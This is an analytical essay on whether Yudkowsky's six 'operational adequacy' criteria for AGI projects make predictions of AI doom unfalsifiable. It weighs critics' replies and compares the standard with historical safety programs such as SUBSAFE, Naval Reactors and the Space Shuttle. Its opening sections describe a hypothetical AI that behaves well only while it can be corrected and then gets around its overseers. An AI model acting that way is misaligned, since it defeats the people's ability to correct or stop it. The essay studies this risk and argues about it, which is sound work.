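# Whether adequacy standards that no institution has met make AI doom unfalsifiable

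## The standard for AI projects and the charge against it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody has settled the exact threshold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) opens by saying that the lack of a concrete definition obscures the gap between existing AI and human ability. For safety, the exact threshold matters less than one likely consequence of crossing it, which is that a system that good at intellectual work might also be good at getting around the people in charge of it.

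Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so they have to infer from a system's behavior what goals it has learned. That inference can be wrong, and a system might behave well only while people can correct it. If it is also better than people at planning, science and persuasion, its developers may not get a chance to fix it and try again. In the worst case, its goals are incompatible with human survival and everyone dies. Many people who work on AI think this outcome is unlikely or that ordinary engineering will prevent it.

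Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI doom is the likely outcome. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has been making the case for longer than almost anyone. He sets a low bar for "alignment". In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect failure, he says that even getting a significant chance of any survivors is too difficult. But he thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He wrote there that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without one, a great deal depends on who makes the attempt and how well they run it.

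### A letter about a project worth joining

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky to list the qualities of a good AGI project that someone who wanted to serve the common good could join. His reply that November is now known as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). The six dimensions are trustworthy command, research closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset, and resources. A project is "operationally adequate" if it does well enough on all six to have a real chance of building AGI safely.

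The phrase became public before the essay did. MIRI (2017) used it in a fundraising post in December 2017, with a one-sentence list of the criteria and a promise to say more. In a forum post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a member of the institute explained that some of the topics were sensitive and that the staff had gone back and forth over how to discuss them. They had also repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked. Rob Bensinger of MIRI eventually proposed releasing something close to the original draft. It went up on 30 May 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, with reminders throughout that the text dated from 2017.

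The researcher had asked what "minimal, adequate, and good" performance would look like on each dimension. Yudkowsky answered that he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, but he still described several levels: token, improving, adequate and, for some dimensions, excellent. For operational security, token means that random people cannot wander through the building, improving means that your little brother cannot steal the code, and adequate means that a major government cannot steal it quietly without unusual effort. Excellent means military-grade protection.

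Only three of the six dimensions have an "excellent" grade, and each comes with a warning. For command, Yudkowsky knows of no incremental step toward it that would not make matters worse. For security, he doubts that a project could seek military-grade protection without harming itself, because he does not expect trustworthy command or good intentions from any body able to provide it. For resources, a failed attempt could leave behind a worse competitor. Resources is also the only dimension with an "unrealistic" grade, which describes a single global project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, free of control by self-interested politicians, with orders of magnitude more computing power and research talent than anyone else. Yudkowsky advises that nobody try to create it. The standard a project has to meet is therefore "adequate" on all six dimensions at once.

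### What "adequate" requires

Trustworthy command is about who decides, legally and in practice, what happens to the project's code, including any AGI already running. Yudkowsky wants everyone in the chain of command, including every board member, to be fully aware that alignment is difficult and dangerous. He also wants a board that will not object if the technical leaders keep a means of erasing the disks at hand in case the board suddenly decides to release the AI to the public, which most company boards would consider sabotage. His example of a project that might miss even the token grade was OpenAI, where Elon Musk then sat on the board (he left in February 2018). By Yudkowsky's account, Musk had apparently wanted, as of late 2015, to open-source AI of superhuman ability, and the project would miss the grade if he could sway a majority of the board.

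Research closure is a project's ability to keep its ideas and code from spreading. At the token level, researchers may decline to publish a discovery that would help others build more powerful systems, but they do so at some sacrifice, and a colleague always objects that somebody else will publish the same idea in six months. In an adequate project, everyone understands and agrees with the policy, and information goes only to the people who need it. Closure matters because a careful project whose insights leak to careless competitors loses the time it meant to spend on being careful.

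Operational security covers theft, and its adequate grade is concrete enough for an inspector to check. An adequate project screens every member as governments do for security clearances. It runs its code in an airgapped server room, with no connection to outside networks, and never on a rented cloud service. Guards with security clearances stand inside the room. Major governments cannot "silently and unnoticeably" take the code without a nonroutine effort, though a state that mounted a special operation, or did not mind getting caught, might still succeed.

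Commitment to the common good is harder to inspect. The leaders and staff of an adequate project are explicitly committed to a long-run goal something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In the short run he mainly wants restraint. The project's people would not act on every idea that seemed good to them, and their first priority would be not destroying humanity. He asks for moral humility that affects policy, so a mission statement that changes nothing would not be enough. To earn the token grade, a project needs little more than leaders who don't talk openly about how good a dictatorship would be if they ran it.

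Resources give a project lead time, the period for which it could pause for safety work before a less careful rival caught up. A project's resources are adequate if it can get things done two years ahead of anyone else and competitors have no obvious way to close the gap, even if they concentrated on it. Yudkowsky's opening summary mentions a lead of only a year or more, but he later rates that lead as only "improving". The obvious candidate in 2017 was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because of its concentration of talent and its unshared tools. It would still have needed to become adequate on the other dimensions and to publish less to keep its advantage.

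He regarded alignment mindset as the hardest of the six to obtain. An adequate project has realized that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead understands machine cognition in depth, has already come up with deep new alignment measures, and has "effectively unlimited political capital" to get the job done. Everyone else on the project expects the work to be extremely hard and dangerous. The team aims for the least capable AGI that could still stop the next project from destroying the world, since a safe system is little use if an unsafe one follows it a few months later. It also writes down the assumptions behind its alignment work in neutral terms and keeps checking whether they are true.

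### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

That last requirement comes from computer security. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how they can be made to fail. He suspected that this way of looking at the world was far harder to teach than technical knowledge.

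Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia from security mindset in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. He uses "security mindset" to mean the habit of looking for the hidden assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an intruder will read the file, and so hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is also on the machine, where an intruder may find it. Hiding more keys in more places does not help much, because the protections do not fail independently. Someone who has found a way to read straight from the disk can probably read all of the keys. All of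 these defenses assume that certain data will stay unread.

Somebody with security mindset tries to do without the assumption. Instead of the password, the computer can store a one-way hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles the typed password and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who steals the whole file still has nothing that the login screen will accept. Coral would still protect the file, but as a second line of defense.

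For AGI, the equivalent of the password file is a belief such as "it won't improve that fast". According to MIRI's dialogue, if a system would harm people after gaining abilities overnight, its designers should build a different system rather than estimate how likely such a jump is.

Security mindset is hard to hire for. Yudkowsky borrows an observation from the investor Paul Graham that people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, while most chief executives lack it and so cannot tell whom to hire. If security mindset works the same way, founders who lack it will be unable to distinguish an expert from someone in a suit who talks soberly about risk. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that, as the world then stood, getting this dimension of a project right essentially meant trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with a qualification about Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.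 He had no instructions that did not depend on particular people, and he called that lack the reason why this dimension is "the real killer". Because the standard depends on two or three named people, readers may suspect that nobody else can meet it.

### The verdict of 2017

Yudkowsky told the researcher who wanted a project to join that there were "literally zero", and none that came close. A few weeks later, MIRI said publicly, in milder terms, that it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions, though it could see various ways projects might meet them.

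The verdict had not changed by the time the essay came out. In a comment beneath it, Bensinger wrote that no AGI project in 2022 was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions, and that he did not think a secret project plausibly could be. A reader called Raemon, explaining why the forum was featuring the essay, had the sense that no AI company had adequate infrastructure for deploying AGI safely. These are the opinions of people who already found the standard persuasive, and neither had audited a company against it.

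### The charge

Put the standard and the verdict together, and add a guess about the future, and they yield a short argument:

1. If the project that builds AGI is not operationally adequate, the result is catastrophe.
2. No organization has ever been operationally adequate.
3. None will become so before somebody builds AGI.
4. So when somebody builds AGI, the result is catastrophe.

This summary is starker than the essay, in which Yudkowsky writes more often of chances than of certainties. He describes secrecy, for instance, as a condition for success to have a probability "significantly greater than zero". The second line also extends his verdict, which concerned AI projects, to organizations of every kind, including the armies, laboratories and power companies that have handled dangerous technology before.

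The third line is a forecast that MIRI was not yet making in December 2017. Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic than the argument requires. In a 2021 conversation, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. On that view, even an adequate project might not save anyone. In 2022 he declared survival "unattainable", and Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, reports that his pessimism has remained stable since.

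Critics complain that reasoning of this kind plays with words, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that it leads to despair. These complaints are easily confused, but an answer to one may not answer the others. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that an infection is fatal without a drug nobody has yet made. The doctor is not playing with words, and the hospital's records could prove the claim wrong, but the patient may still despair.

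One complaint is that the conclusion is true by definition. If "adequate" simply means "good enough to survive", the argument's first line holds whatever the world is like, and the argument contains no information about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) come closest to making this complaint in print. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, they object to a "stark binary choice" between alignment and extinction that leaves no room for partial solutions.

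Barnett and colleagues also argue that the claim cannot be tested. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones. They direct both criticisms at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, not at the six dimensions themselves.

Yudkowsky himself wrote down the complaint that the standard leads to despair, in the same month as the essay. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and Coral tells her that the project is doomed unless somebody with full security mindset helps to run it from the top. Amber calls this an unreasonably difficult requirement and asks whether Coral could back down on it a little. Coral refuses, and Amber says that if all of it is true, she doesn't see how she can win.

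## Whether doom follows by definition

According to the first line of the argument, catastrophe results if the project that builds AGI is not operationally adequate. The strength of this claim depends on what "adequate" means.

If "adequate" means only "good enough to survive", the claim that inadequate projects lead to doom is true by definition, but it doesn't imply that doom will happen. Similarly, a teacher who says that students who aren't good enough to pass will fail hasn't said that any student will fail. The argument also needs the premise that no project will be adequate, which under this definition just restates the conclusion. With that premise the argument is valid, but it can persuade only people who already believe the conclusion.

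If "adequate" means meeting the six conditions on Yudkowsky's list, the first line becomes a prediction, for example that a company that rents its servers and leads its rivals by six months will not end up with a safe AGI, or will not stay ahead long enough for its safety to matter. That prediction could be false, because alignment might turn out to be easy enough for a careless company to manage. One of the conditions, secrecy, might even make a project less safe. A commenter called CronoDAS objected beneath Yudkowsky's essay that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that every additional person who knows about a project can warn its members against doing something stupid.

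An argument fails if it uses both meanings. Its first line is impossible to dispute under the empty meaning. The writer then uses the list to show that no project qualifies, which is easy because anyone can point to the rented servers. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the word has changed its meaning between the two steps.

In 2017 MIRI mostly used "adequate" to mean meeting the criteria on the list. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Bensinger quoted MIRI's strategy document from that year, which gives two factors that would probably explain a success: a technological lead held by an operationally adequate project, and developers who understand their system well enough to say which problem each part of it is solving. If "adequate" had meant "good enough to survive", MIRI would not have needed to add the second factor. Bensinger called adequacy "really basic stuff", more like a set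 of obvious boxes to check.

Even so, the list alone does not establish the first line. MIRI's staff worked backward from a good outcome, asking at each stage what would most likely lead to it, until they reached steps people could take now. They called the result their "mainline" success scenario. But the most likely route to survival may not be the only one. Anyone who says that a project outside the mainline scenario means catastrophe also has to show that the other routes would fail.

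### What an outsider could check

A list of conditions is more useful if someone other than its author can tell whether a project meets them. Operational security is the easiest to check, because an inspector can trace the cables out of a server room and count the guards. Staff screening is also easy to verify, although it may not measure the right thing. A commenter, lc, explained under the essay that government clearances mostly filter out likely spies, and that they are better at catching lies about bad behavior than the behavior itself. They don't show whether a person can keep a secret.

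Lc suggested testing that directly by promising Paul in section A a bonus if he can get someone in section B to tell him something confidential. Section B may report his suspicious questions, turn him away without reporting them, or give him what he wants. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the project, and it tests research closure as well as security.

Lead time is harder to measure because a rival may be hiding a stronger system, but people can still argue about it with ordinary evidence. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying for the United States, would rate as "improving" on resources if it began work on AGI. Lc disagreed. The agency does well at tasks like breaking into a brand of router, where even a nontechnical boss can see whether the attack worked, but lc expected its leaders to be easy to fool about AI research.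 People who know the agency could judge who is right.

An inspector can partly check trustworthy command and commitment to the common good from documents, such as the contract that says who controls the code. But an adequate board must also be "fully aware of the difficulty and danger of alignment", and nobody can be aware of a difficulty that doesn't exist. A board that studied the question and concluded that alignment was only moderately hard would fail this condition for disagreeing with Yudkowsky. Whether it deserved to fail would depend on who was right, so an assessor cannot grade the board without first taking a position on how hard alignment is.

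### Who can recognize the skill

Outsiders can also check parts of the alignment-mindset condition. They can ask to see the written list of assumptions and find out whether the technical lead has the power to stop a launch. But the lead must also have shown an ability to come up with deep new alignment measures, and someone has to judge which measures are deep. Yudkowsky thought that people without that skill might not be able to judge this, which left essentially himself and Soares as judges.

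In 2022 Yudkowsky made a broader claim in *AGI Ruin*, that the field of AI safety has no "recognition function" for distinguishing real progress from other work. He wrote that funders cannot judge the work unless he stands over their shoulders. He said he did not understand his own ability to notice lethal difficulties without being argued into it, and did not know how to train it in others. In his view, reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, since that required being able to write the list from scratch, unprompted.

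The charge of circularity is strongest here. A project passes if it has someone with the skill, but only people with the skill can judge who has it, and the people Yudkowsky credits with it say that no project passes. If an outsider asks why a laboratory's safety team does not count, the answer eventually depends on the judgment of Yudkowsky, who set the standard.

This still does not make doom true by definition. A piano is either in tune or not, even if a deaf inspector cannot hear which, and he can find out with a frequency meter. Outsiders have no comparable instrument for detecting alignment mindset. They also lack the established practice that someone inspecting ordinary software can use for comparison. In MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, Coral and Amber are discussing a system so new that its builders would have to invent their own best practices.

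The problem also matters less because a project must meet all six conditions to pass. A project that runs its code on a rented cloud service fails no matter what anyone thinks of its technical lead. The disputed condition would determine the result only for a project that had met the other five.

Relying on the other five has a drawback, however. Renting servers leads to catastrophe only if somebody steals the code and then runs it more recklessly than its owners would have. A project that overlooks the fatal flaw in its own alignment plan can cause a catastrophe without any theft. So a shortfall in alignment mindset is the hardest to prove, even though it leads to catastrophe more directly than a shortfall in security, which is the easiest to prove.

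### What an independent check would look like

A test for alignment mindset would have to be independent of the opinions of Yudkowsky and the people he trusts. Computer security has something close to such a test, because intruders break into systems whose designers missed something. This may be why Yudkowsky advised anyone who insisted on doing this "the impossible way" to start with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a brilliant machine learning researcher.

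The top-rated comment on *AGI Ruin* claimed that many other people could have written such a list, so in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) Yudkowsky invited readers to outdo him at listing principles of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. His own attempt ran to 2,169 words and took an afternoon. He added that he did not really believe in such tests, since other people could design many that he would fail by building them around whatever they found easy. One reader produced fifteen ideas in about forty minutes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did not write a list, and guessed that the outcome would "come down to a question of taste". That seems right, since there was no agreed way to score the entries.

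Christiano offered a different kind of evidence that the skill is less rare than Yudkowsky thinks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he pointed to a report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, written by his own organization, the Alignment Research Center. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half are the same, and he considered the rest, if anything, more important. But he was judging his own group's work, so an outsider who doubted one expert's judgment has reason to doubt Christiano's as well.

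Christiano also argued that if twenty years of evidence support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share them. As a test, he offered to compete with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky thought relevant.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, recalled that Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked failed predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Reflecting on the post later, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer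 to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

A selection like this is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's forecasting, and even weaker evidence about whether he can find the flaw in someone's design. It does suggest that he once badly overrated his understanding of how to build AI. That matters somewhat when a standard requires outsiders to rely on his understanding of how to align it.

As a more direct check, one team could plant flaws in proposed designs for controlling an AI, and another could count how many each candidate finds unaided, giving a score that outsiders could read. The score would cover only part of the skill, though. The forum post *Security Mindset* explains that a designer can keep finding and patching flaws forever, and that a secure system also requires a strong positive argument that it is secure.

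Yudkowsky would probably object, as he argued in *AGI Ruin*, that people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback may not do as well without it. But in the same passage he saw more hope in promising to pay large sums retroactively to anyone who produced good alignment work. That scheme requires someone who can recognize good work once it exists. If only Yudkowsky and his colleagues can do that, outsiders still have to rely on their judgment. If other people can, they could start by grading the work that laboratories have already published.

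### Inadequate for what?

In April 2023 Bensinger published ten reasons for expecting AGI to end in ruin, and two readers objected on Twitter from opposite sides. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk, felt that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, because it depended on people reacting too late and failing to coordinate, and on governments being feckless. He thought it came across as overconfident because sociology is not predictable. Stefan Schubert, a philosopher, complained that nine of the ten reasons were about AI systems and only one was about how society would respond. That would be fine in a warning, which is meant to provoke a response, but a prediction of what will actually happen has to account for the response too.

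Bensinger replied to both in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He wrote that society's response "can only be inadequate given some model of what's required for adequacy". Someone who thinks alignment is easy will not care that very few people work on it, and someone who sees no need for a slowdown will not be alarmed that governments have not capped large training runs.

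This is a good answer to the charge of playing with words, because a ladder is too short only for a particular wall, and the height of the wall is a matter of fact. But it also means that complaints about lazy governments and careless companies prove nothing until somebody has shown how much the problem requires, just as describing a ladder can't show that it is too short.

Schubert came back with an argument that he thought many people would make:

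1. Whether there will be AI doom depends on how society responds.
2. It is uncertain how society will respond.
3. So it is uncertain whether there will be AI doom, and the probability isn't very high.

A person can be unsure how society will respond and still be confident that the response will be inadequate. Someone with no idea where a roulette ball will land can still be confident that it won't land on 17. Similarly, if society could respond in a hundred equally likely ways and only three would prevent catastrophe, a person who had no idea which response would occur could still be 97% sure of catastrophe.

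Bensinger gave a similar answer. He agreed there was a tension, and called uncertainty about society one of the biggest reasons he still had hope. But he argued that when a plan requires enough of civilization, people can be fairly confident that civilization won't carry it out, even if they can't predict what it will do instead. A public panic might delay superintelligence by five or even twenty years, but he would still expect catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 rather than 2035.

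Schubert's argument is a stronger objection when applied to the figure of three in a hundred, because that figure depends on how hard the problem is, which is also uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy enough for seventy of the hundred responses to work, and an 80% chance that only three would. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 16%. That is more than five times the original 3%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks.

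Bensinger came close to granting this. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment's difficulty is plausibly an even larger source of hope than uncertainty about society, since no amount of failed work can rule out a brilliant new approach tomorrow. He was still willing to bet strongly against a miracle, because of the visible obstacles and the number of failed attempts. Christiano infers much less from the failures, because society has put very little total effort into alignment and "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

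Bensinger had treated the "deployment problem" (how to keep everyone else from destroying the world once AGI exists) as separate from society's response. Moskovitz rejected this division and counted the problem as part of the response, along with regulation, races between companies, and decisions about what to open-source.

Bensinger conceded that society matters here, since people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world may also disagree about whether a good project would have eight or twelve months to act. By the same reasoning, the two-year lead in Yudkowsky's standard is partly a claim about how rivals behave. But Bensinger maintained that he needs only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

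That claim does look weak. If each of the fifty companies had a 5% chance of using its dangerous AGI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 92%. But the companies' choices are not independent, because a single law or bad scare could restrain all fifty. And if fifty companies have dangerous AGI, society has already failed to stop it from spreading, which is a large part of what Moskovitz wanted to argue about.

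### A technical problem, given society as it is

Yudkowsky had faced the same question in the 2021 conversation about AGI interventions, when an anonymous participant asked whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties. He answered "Technical difficulties" and added that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly improved. A participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem, because humanity was failing to coordinate not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

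So he calls the problem technical because he has already assumed that society will not do much better than it ever has. In an exchange that Bensinger quotes, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pressed him on how governments would react, and he asked why anyone would expect him to know. He claimed only to be skeptical of "political things that go better than any political thing has ever gone before".

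His answer weakens the charge that doom follows by definition. If his pessimism starts from the difficulty of alignment, then the demands on organizations follow from that difficulty. A technical discovery could quickly reduce those demands, which would be impossible if they were fixed by definition.

But his answer also separates the two meanings of "adequate". If even well-coordinated projects would fail, a project could meet all six conditions and still have no real chance of building AGI safely. Anyone who still uses "adequate" to mean whatever would give a project that chance has returned to the empty meaning, and a critic could not refute them by finding a company that met all six conditions.

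It also makes the question of who can judge more important. The argument now depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and an outsider who cannot tell a deep alignment measure from a shallow one will have trouble judging that. Yudkowsky has at least written down his reasons for thinking the problem is hard, so other people can examine them one at a time. Christiano replied with nineteen points of agreement and twenty-seven of disagreement.

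## Whether any organization has met such a standard

The second line of the argument is that no organization has ever been operationally adequate. That claim can be tested against history. No navy or space agency has tried to meet Yudkowsky's six conditions as written, because they include things these organizations don't need, such as an alignment team. But several have handled technology in which small mistakes can kill people, and they have needed much of what he asks for, such as leaders who can stop the work and staff who look for flaws nobody has thought of yet.

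Whether an organization became safe before or after a disaster also matters. Yudkowsky expects the builders of AGI to face what he calls a first critical try, the first time an AI system is powerful enough that nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards. An organization that became safe after a disaster shows that people can run a dangerous technology well, but not that they can do it before anything has gone wrong.

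### Submarines after the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave a congressional committee the Navy's best guess at what happened. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. When the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, ice seems to have blocked the air pipes.

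Ultrasound tests had given the shipyard a warning. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure, and inspectors tested 145 of them during her last maintenance period, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were bad.

The Navy immediately limited how deep any of its submarines could dive, and within two months it created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. For every part that matters to either goal, workers sign records of what they installed and how, and people who do not answer to the project's manager check the records. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence" and will not certify a submarine without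 them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's alignment-mindset condition, which depends a great deal on who does the work.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the uncertified USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. NAVSEA's article *USS Thresher* (2023) gives the same figures. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about twenty submarines between 1963 and 2023.

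This comparison probably makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the number of accidental losses depends on how one counts them. For example, two accidents in 1969 do not count as losses. The unfinished USS *Guitarro* sank at a shipyard pier, and the USS *Chopper*, an older submarine with a test depth of 400 feet, lost power and plunged until its bow was more than 1,000 feet down. The *Chopper* returned to port, but the Navy retired it within days. Many of the earlier submarines on Cox's list collided with ships, ran aground or suffered battery explosions, and better pipe joints would not have saved them. Changes in engines and navigation therefore account for some of the improvement. Still, the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

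In the mid-1980s, after two decades of success, the Navy reviewed the program and found "an unacceptable level of complacency". People had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. The reviewers caught this before another submarine sank, partly because the Navy had just set up an independent office to audit the work.

SUBSAFE has something close to Yudkowsky's trustworthy command, since the people who set safety requirements can overrule those with a schedule to keep. It also assumes that work is faulty until somebody proves otherwise, which is a large part of security mindset. But the Navy achieved this only after losing a ship and 129 people, and only for one kind of danger. Other offices handle fires, weapons and reactors.

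### A reactor program that started safe

Naval Reactors, the office that designs and oversees the Navy's nuclear engines, is a better counterexample than SUBSAFE to the claim that nobody gets it right the first time. SUBSAFE grew out of flooding accidents, but the Navy's nuclear safety program began with its first nuclear ship, the USS *Nautilus*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, compares NASA with Naval Reactors and other organizations that manage high risks well.

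The Board reported that by 2003 the nuclear Navy had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) put the total at more than 7,600 reactor-years by the end of 2024, with 97 reactors in operation and 177 million miles "safely steamed".

Several of the program's practices resemble those in Yudkowsky's essay. The director serves for at least eight years, and the program is responsible for a reactor from the first research to its disposal. Staff record the reasons for every technical requirement, so that a successor who wants to drop one can learn its purpose. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers any, managers have to find the weaknesses themselves. The program also studies other organizations' disasters. By 2003 it had taught more than 5,000 of its personnel about the loss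 of the shuttle *Challenger*, while NASA, in the Board's view, had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

Naval Reactors had someone like the technical leader with "effectively unlimited political capital" whom Yudkowsky wanted. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for about three decades, and Congress protected him when the Navy was ready to retire him in the 1950s. The program was also ahead of the Soviet Union's. The *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine did.

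The comparison with AGI has limits. Physicists had been running reactors since 1942, and Rickover's engineers tested a full-scale version of the *Nautilus* plant on land in Idaho before the submarine sailed. A serious accident would have been terrible, but the survivors could have investigated it and built a better reactor.

Another limit is that an organization can have a perfect record on the danger it was set up to control while a different danger destroys the whole system, as the loss of the *Thresher* shows. The submarine's reactor shut down after the electrical failure, leaving the vessel without power to drive itself to the surface. Everyone aboard died, but the sinking does not count as a reactor accident.

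### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with a crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that if management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

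The shuttle's final record, two losses in 135 flights, settles this disagreement. If each flight had independently carried a 1 in 100,000 risk, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 39%.

Feynman was most interested in how the managers had convinced themselves of their number. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. Because tests suggested that a ring would not fail until the damage was three times as deep, officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a crack appears a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack.

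He found similar reasoning about the main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA moved toward counting only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* describes a risk model that NASA built after *Columbia* and applied to each earlier launch. In hindsight, the first crew had about a 1 in 12 chance of dying. Just before the twenty-fifth flight, *Challenger*'s last, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Most of the difference came from problems that NASA knew about but underestimated, such as the O-rings and the insulating foam that later broke *Columbia*'s wing.

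The Shuttle did not become steadily safer as NASA gained experience. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events like the two disasters. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk rose by about 80% after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive, and more debris began to hit the orbiter.

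NASA also failed to learn enough from a disaster. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told it to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and left much of the safety work dependent on money from the programs the office was supposed to check. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems. The Shuttle had no close competitor, but its managers still worked under schedule pressure, which suggests that a lead over rivals does not by itself give a project time to be careful.

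The Shuttle's onboard software did much better than other parts of the program. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) writes that it had an extraordinarily low rate of errors in flight. She credits detailed planning before coding, extensive testing and record keeping, and NASA's refusal to hand control to a contractor. The same agency could therefore meet a high standard in one department while failing it in another. A single verdict on NASA would miss this difference, and a single verdict on an AI company might miss a similar one.

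### Nuclear weapons

No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorization, although a list the Defense Department published in 1981 describes 32 accidents involving such weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961, for example, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer, concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

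Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about forty years, attributes the record to simple mechanical designs based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb. Incompatibility means the bomb responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means a fire or crash will disable some essential part before the other protections fail. Engineers developed this combination largely in response to the crashes of the 1960s, so the weapons program did not have it on the first attempt and until then relied on weaker protections and some luck.

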